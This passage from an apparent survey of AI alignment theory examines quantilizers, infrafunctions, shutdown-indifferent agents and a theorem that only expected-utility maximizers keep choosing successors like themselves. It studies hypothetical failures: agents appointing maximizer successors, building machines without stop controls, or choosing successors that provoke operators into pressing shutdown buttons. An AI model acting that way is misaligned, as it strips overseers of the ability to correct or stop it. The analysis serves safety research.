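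The two had different base distributions in mind. The commenter meant an accurate record of how some acceptably safe agent behaves. Gillen asked how anyone could know that the agent was safe without running it many times, which would mean sampling its most dangerous behavior too. Testers would indeed need about three million trials without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that an agent takes some disastrous action less than one time in a million, and the trials would have to be realistic enough for a disaster to be possible.

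Gillen preferred a distribution that covers many kinds of behavior, because one that includes only approved behavior would limit the agent's abilities too much. The commenter suggested a compromise, a distribution based on what people do through a particular interface in a limited setting, but accepted that it might still include "create a successor". The commenter saw no reason for the agent to build a quantilizer rather than a plain optimizer if both were equally probable in that distribution.

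In January 2023, Gillen had proposed getting the bound from machine learning. Designers train a model to predict how good each policy is, then test it on examples held back from training. They then use statistical theory to turn the result into an upper limit on the model's average error, and that limit determines how hard the agent may optimize. Designers can therefore measure ε instead of guessing it.

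As a rough calculation, let utility range from 0 to 1, as in Gillen's proposal, and suppose the designers hold back 10,000 examples to measure error. For 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for this purpose, adds about 0.012 to the measured average error. Even with a measured error near zero, a 0.1-quantilizer could lose up to 0.12, which might be tolerable. A 0.01-quantilizer could lose up to 1.2, more than the whole range of utility, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Sharper inequalities would help when the measured error is tiny, and more data would help generally. Limits that rely on theory alone can be much looser. Gillen cites one that puts a digit-recognition network's error below about 16 percent, when its estimated true error was 1.8 percent.

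The held-back examples must also come from the base distribution and carry correct labels. If people can't tell that a plan would create a dangerous optimizer, they will label it as good, and the measured error won't include the harm that matters most.

### Whether the agents it builds stay mild

Appel proved that an agent whose infrafunction is updated in the right way has no incentive to exchange it for another objective. This guarantee doesn't extend to sub-agents, because in the theorem the agent chooses only its own future behavior, and anything it builds is part of the environment. A plan that includes building a maximizer gets a low score only if some utility function in the infrafunction's set assigns a low value to its consequences.

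Gillen argued informally that infrafunctions could help here. An infrafunction can cover what happens in the world as well as what the agent does. Designers could then draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and let the worst-case utility fall sharply outside them. An agent considering whether to build an optimizer could predict that the optimizer would cross a boundary, and so reject the plan. A quantilizer's protection, by contrast, has to be in its base distribution from the start. Gillen also argued that because worst-case scoring motivates the agent to randomize, the agent will build others that randomize in the same way.

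Gillen didn't give the support the last step needs. The step works if the infrafunction treats a sub-agent's actions like the agent's own, or if dangerous sub-agents reliably lead to unfamiliar situations. A maximizer that did its damage in familiar-looking ways would meet neither condition. For narrow work, such as scheduling flights, the agent might also be right to build a plain optimizer, since the optimizer's effects would stay within the boundaries.

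Gillen saw another drawback and thought it was unavoidable. An agent that judges plans by whether the world stays familiar will object to unfamiliar situations no matter who causes them, so it has the same reason to stop people from crossing the boundaries as it has to stop its sub-agents.

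## The theorem that only maximizers always choose successors like themselves

Appel's agent keeps randomizing because it takes into account what it would have done in branches that never happened. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, which appeared online by June 2026, considers agents that ignore such branches and respond only to the options in front of them. It proves that, among these agents, only expected utility maximizers always choose successors like themselves.

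### Starting without a utility function

Most arguments for maximizing expected utility begin with preferences. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* describes the best-known one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility breaks at least one of a few rules for consistent preferences. An agent that breaks the rules will accept some series of choices that leaves it worse off than it could have been. For example, it might pay to swap an apple for bread, then swap the bread for chocolate and the chocolate for an apple, and end up with what it started with, minus the money it paid.

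The post on succession objects that this assumes the agent minds losing money. A traveler might happily pay to go in circles between cities. Some other arguments for maximizing go further and assume a utility function from the start.

Appel's proposition that a maximizer has no use for randomness doesn't show that a quantilizer, which doesn't maximize, would delete its random draw. The succession theorem does apply to quantilizers, because it assumes nothing about what the agent prefers.

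### The two axioms

A *scenario* is a numbered list of actions, each of which leads to a lottery over outcomes. Every scenario has the same number of actions, at least two, and there are finitely many outcomes. Given a scenario, the agent assigns a probability to each action.

The post calls an agent *consequentialist* if those probabilities depend only on the list of lotteries. This axiom is very permissive. It is satisfied by an agent that always takes action 1, one that picks at random, and one that takes the action with the expected value closest to 12. An agent violates it only if its probabilities could differ for the same list, perhaps because it remembers an option it once had.

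The other axiom, *reflective stability*, concerns a leader who is about to retire. The leader knows which scenarios a successor might face and how probable each is, but not which will occur. Averaging what a candidate would bring about across the scenarios gives a single lottery for that candidate. The leader therefore faces another numbered list of lotteries and applies the usual rule to it.

If at least one candidate would get the same results as the leader in every scenario, reflective stability requires the leader's choice to have the same overall results as appointing that candidate. Only results count under this definition, so the leader may appoint a successor that reasons quite differently. Yudkowsky instead defines stability by whether a successor *thinks* like its maker in some respect.

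The agent that aims for 12 shows how a rule can fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its successor is equally likely to face either of two scenarios.

| | Copy of the leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario offering 12 or 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Scenario offering 4 or 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 9 | 12 |

The leader appoints the rival because the rival's average is exactly 12, even though the rival disagrees with the leader in both scenarios. A maximizer would take 20 and 6, for an average of 13. No candidate can beat the average of the best available results, so a maximizer never does better by appointing a successor other than its own copy.

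### How the proof works

The theorem is that a consequentialist agent is reflectively stable for every number of scenarios if and only if it maximizes expected utility. The table illustrates why maximizers are stable. It is harder to show that no other consequentialist agent is stable for every number of scenarios.

The proof treats lotteries as points in space. With three outcomes, the lotteries fill a triangle, and each corner is a lottery that guarantees one outcome. An agent that can randomize among its actions can reach any point between the lotteries those actions produce. When it chooses one point, it rejects the shifts in probability that would have moved it to any other point within reach.

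The key step shows that a stable agent can't decline a shift in one scenario and decline its exact reverse in another. If it did, one could build two set-ups that give the leader the same list but require different answers.

For example, suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.8 has the task of painting a car pink and can take two actions with equal base probabilities. One action certainly succeeds and the other certainly fails. The quantilizer counts all 0.5 of the better action's base probability and 0.3 of the worse one's, so it succeeds with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. It could have made success more likely or less likely, so it has declined both a shift toward success and the reverse shift in a single scenario.

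Now let it choose a successor in two set-ups, each with two equally likely scenarios. The figures are chances of success.

| Set-up | Candidate | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting task both times | 1 (like the leader) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| | 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Painting task, or a task where every action has a 0.375 chance | 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
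| | 2 (like the leader) | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

In both set-ups, the leader sees a list containing 0.625 and 0.5, in that order. Since it is consequentialist, it must respond the same way each time. But stability requires a result of 0.625 when both tasks are painting and 0.5 in the other set-up. The quantilizer gets 0.625 × 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.578, so it fails the stability requirement in both.

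This step already rules out any agent that deliberately mixes actions with different results, because such an agent could always have leaned further either way. The rest of the proof recovers a utility function:

- Suppose a stable agent declines one shift in one scenario and a different shift in another. Then there is a succession set-up in which it declines any weighted average of the two, because it passes over a candidate that would make both.
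- The declined shifts therefore form a convex set, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. The reversed shifts form another convex set, and by the key step the two sets don't overlap.
- A standard result in geometry, the hyperplane separation theorem, supplies a flat boundary between them. The direction at right angles to this boundary assigns a number to each outcome. No shift the agent declined would have raised the average of those numbers, so they serve as its utility function.

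If several options tie for best, the same argument produces a second utility function that breaks the tie, then another if needed. The post's definition of a maximizer includes agents that use such a ranked series of utility functions. A maximizer that tosses a coin between equally good but different outcomes fails the axiom, even though the toss doesn't lower its expected utility.

### A quantilizer that can appoint a maximizer

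The post mentions neither quantilizers nor off switches, so applying its theorem to them is an inference from its definitions.

Suppose somebody offers the pink-car quantilizer a choice between a maximizer and a copy of itself, again with equal base probabilities. The maximizer would certainly paint the car, while the copy would paint it with probability 0.625, so the maximizer ranks first. The quantilizer appoints the maximizer with probability 0.625 and keeps its own design with probability 0.375. If the same choice comes up three times, the design survives with probability 0.375³, or about 5 percent. A copy that can appoint a successor is worth more than 0.625 but still less than a maximizer, so the ranking doesn't change.

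The chance of a pink car rises from 62.5 percent with no handover to 86 percent after one choice of successor and 98 percent after three. If painting the car pink also does 10 units of hidden harm, the expected harm rises from 6.25, Taylor's ceiling for the original task, to about 9.8 after three handovers. The ceiling theorem still holds, but the base level of harm that it multiplies is higher because half the base probability at each handover falls on appointing a maximizer.

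Changing the utility function doesn't solve this. If the designers give the agent a utility function that ranks a copy of itself above a maximizer, it picks the copy with probability 0.625, so its design survives three choices with probability 0.625³, or about 24 percent. This happens because the agent uses the random draw for every choice, including its choice of successor. Lowering q to 0.5 makes this agent always take the better of its two options, which makes it a maximizer.

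These figures are much worse than they need to be because they assume equal base probabilities. A quantilizer would keep its design much longer if its base distribution made appointing a maximizer very rare. The theorem classes both agents simply as unstable, without indicating how quickly a design is likely to disappear.

The theorem may not cover the quantilizers Taylor had in mind. A consequentialist agent can weight actions only by their position on the list or by their lotteries, but a base distribution copied from people depends on what the actions are. People often hire a painter and almost never build a maximizer, even if both plans have the same chance of success. A quantilizer based on such people can respond differently to two lists that have the same lotteries in the same order, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

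That doesn't make it stable, since the p/q rule still applies. But if its base distribution gives zero probability to every way of building a maximizer, the design can survive this kind of choice indefinitely without contradicting the theorem.

### An indifferent agent that stays exactly as it is

The agent that Soares and colleagues describe maximizes U, the combined utility function with its correction term. If U stays fixed, the theorem guarantees that this agent will choose successors that get the same results it would.

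Unfortunately, those results include machines without stop controls. Suppose the agent in the construction example can appoint either a copy of itself or a successor that always includes stop controls. The copy is worth 100 and the other successor 99.9, so the agent appoints the copy. Its design can last for any number of generations, each of which will leave out the controls.

The reasoning that leads a paperclip maximizer to keep its goal also leads this agent to keep U. An agent that keeps its utility function will keep a safety behavior only if that function rewards it, and U doesn't reward a stop control.

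The quantilizer loses its safeguard by a different route.

| | Indifferent agent | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the designers put the safeguard | in the utility function | in the rule for choosing actions |
| Utility function after the handover | the same | the same |
| Rule for choosing actions | still maximizing | may become maximizing |
| What disappears | stop controls on new machines | the random draw |
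| Reason | U doesn't reward stop controls | a maximizer ranks higher than a copy |

A quantilizer that appoints a maximizer may pass on its utility function unchanged, so checking only the successor's goals would not reveal the problem. For the indifferent agent, designers would have to check what U rewards. If they added to U a penalty like Holtman's for losing the ability to stop, the agent would have as much reason to preserve the penalty as the rest of U.

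The 2015 design doesn't specify how the agent breaks ties, so designers could also use the ranked series of utility functions to add a second one that penalizes machines for running after a button press. The agent would then include a stop control whenever this took no extra work, and it would choose successors that did the same. But it would still give up the control to save 0.1 units. If no control was available, it would also have a reason to prevent a press, as long as doing so didn't lower its score on U.

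Designers could instead put the shutdown score first. The theorem allows this too, as long as each score in the ranking is an expected utility. Such an agent would keep its stop controls no matter how much normal work it had to give up. It could therefore waste resources on verifying its own shutdown, as Soares and colleagues feared.

### What it takes to hold U fixed

The correction term depends on what the agent expects, so the timing of the calculation matters. Suppose a successor is equally likely to face a good year, in which its work is worth 10, or a bad year. In a bad year it can work normally, which is worth 1 and leads to no button press. It can also provoke people, who then press the button with probability 0.99. If they don't press it, the successor's work is worth 0.9.

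If the agent calculates the correction after learning what kind of year it is, a copy that works normally is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5. A successor that provokes a press in bad years is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.9 = 5.45. The leader prefers the copy, as the theorem implies for a maximizer.

Now suppose the leader calculates the correction when it makes the appointment. It then values each candidate by the normal utility it expects if nobody presses the button, averaged over both kinds of year. The copy is still worth 5.5. With the provoking successor, nearly all the cases without a press are good years, so that candidate is worth

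(0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 9.9.

The leader appoints the successor that provokes presses, although it wouldn't provoke one itself in a bad year. This is the coin-toss problem showing up as a failure of stability. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the leader isn't maximizing any fixed utility function over outcomes. The value it assigns to one outcome depends on how probable the others are.

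In a footnote, Soares and colleagues say that an agent acting over many steps needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history. That corresponds to recalculating the correction as events unfold, and this recalculation makes the indifferent agent a maximizer here.

### Agents that look at other branches

The theorem doesn't apply to Appel's agent because the agent isn't consequentialist in the post's sense. One of the two utility functions in its set gives option A 10 and option B 0, the other gives A 0 and B 10, and the lower score counts. Suppose its successor is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a scenario where every action leads to A.

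The first agent scores its options from scratch in each scenario and tosses a coin when given A and B. A copy of it would therefore bring about A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter of the time, which scores 2.5. A candidate that always takes B when it can would bring about each half the time, which scores 5. The leader appoints that candidate instead of a copy, so this kind of agent isn't reflectively stable.

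An agent that updates by Appel's rule would take B itself, because the other scenario already produces A. If the choice between A and B were the only scenario, it would toss the coin. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because its choice from the same list changes with the other scenarios. The theorem implies that an agent whose choices don't depend on other branches in this way can't both randomize between different results and be reflectively stable.

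Which property an agent should give up is debatable. In an online discussion that began in December 2022, one researcher argued that a stable agent should keep caring about the branches it didn't end up in, and that expected utility then loses its main justification. That justification relies on the *independence axiom*, under which an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z. Appel's agent breaks this rule because it prefers the coin toss to B, but prefers a half-and-half mixture of B and A to the same mixture of the coin toss and A.

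The researcher claimed that a rational agent doesn't need a utility function, not that it can't have one. Another participant replied that such an agent chooses a whole policy once, so it has no other decisions for that choice to be consistent with.

### When the world reacts to the successor

The theorem also requires the scenarios to be independent of who gets the job. A commenter in the same discussion shows why with an example. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $50, and on heads, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

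An agent that has seen tails and maximizes money from that point on will keep its $50. Before the toss, it would do better to appoint a successor that pays, because that successor's expected gain is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $50 = $499,975, while a copy's is $0. Even a maximizer can therefore have a reason to choose a successor unlike itself. Demski and colleagues excluded such cases with their fairness assumption.

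People can also break this assumption to improve safety. If operators inspect each new machine and refuse to run any without a stop control, the indifferent agent would include the control, because leaving it out would keep the machine from working and lower the agent's normal utility. This protection lasts only as long as the operators can inspect the machines and enforce the rule.

### Objections to the axioms

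One reader argued that the consequentialism axiom is either trivial or false, depending on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome includes the action that led to it, any preference about actions is also a preference about outcomes. If outcomes are only consequences, many agents violate the axiom, because they value some actions for their own sake. The reader's examples include a dancer and someone who wants to move their legs after a long flight.

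The post's author replied that an outcome can be any element of a finite set, as long as every scenario is possible in principle. So "climb the mountain" can't be an action if "didn't climb the mountain and the weather was sunny" is an outcome, because that action couldn't lead to that outcome in any scenario. The author suggested treating reaching the top as a consequence, and something like the signals sent to one's muscles as actions, but accepted that the theorem fails for an agent that cares directly about its actions, and that people aren't consequentialists in this sense.

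The objection has some force for AI safety, because several safeguards depend on treating actions differently even when their results are the same. A base distribution copied from people does this, and a rule against building certain kinds of machine would too. The theorem doesn't show that such safeguards must fail.

Reflective stability is also very demanding because it covers every possible succession set-up. A design fails if it would choose a different kind of successor in even one contrived case that nobody will ever arrange. Designers might be satisfied with a design that fails only in such cases, but the theorem doesn't distinguish it from one that fails at the first opportunity. The theorem's restriction to finitely many outcomes seems less serious for a machine with a bounded task, though the author notes that it prevents the theorem from covering infinite ethics, which concerns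 choices with infinitely large stakes.

*There are no coherence theorems* criticizes more generally the arguments that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. It distinguishes theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's from the claim that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy the theorems' axioms. Arguments for that claim based on exploitable preferences need further assumptions, which may be false. Likewise, the link between this section's two axioms and maximizing is a theorem, but whether real AI systems will satisfy those axioms is a separate question.

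The author doesn't claim that people satisfy them, and notes that people choose their successors about as rarely as they meet somebody trying to exploit their preferences. The author hopes that a similar result applies to thinking. A person picks a plan, observes something, then acts on both, so picking the plan is a little like picking the agent who will act. But the author lists problems with this comparison. People may care about their thoughts for their own sake, and nobody receives a ready-made list of lotteries. Thinking also improves predictions, so it may not help to treat observations as independent of thoughts.

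The comparison is closer for an AI system that writes software or trains its own replacement, because it does choose successors. But the leader in the theorem knows exactly what each candidate would do in every scenario. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* notes that less advanced agents might not be able to preserve their understanding when they modify themselves. Such an agent could follow a stable rule and still mistakenly appoint a successor unlike itself.
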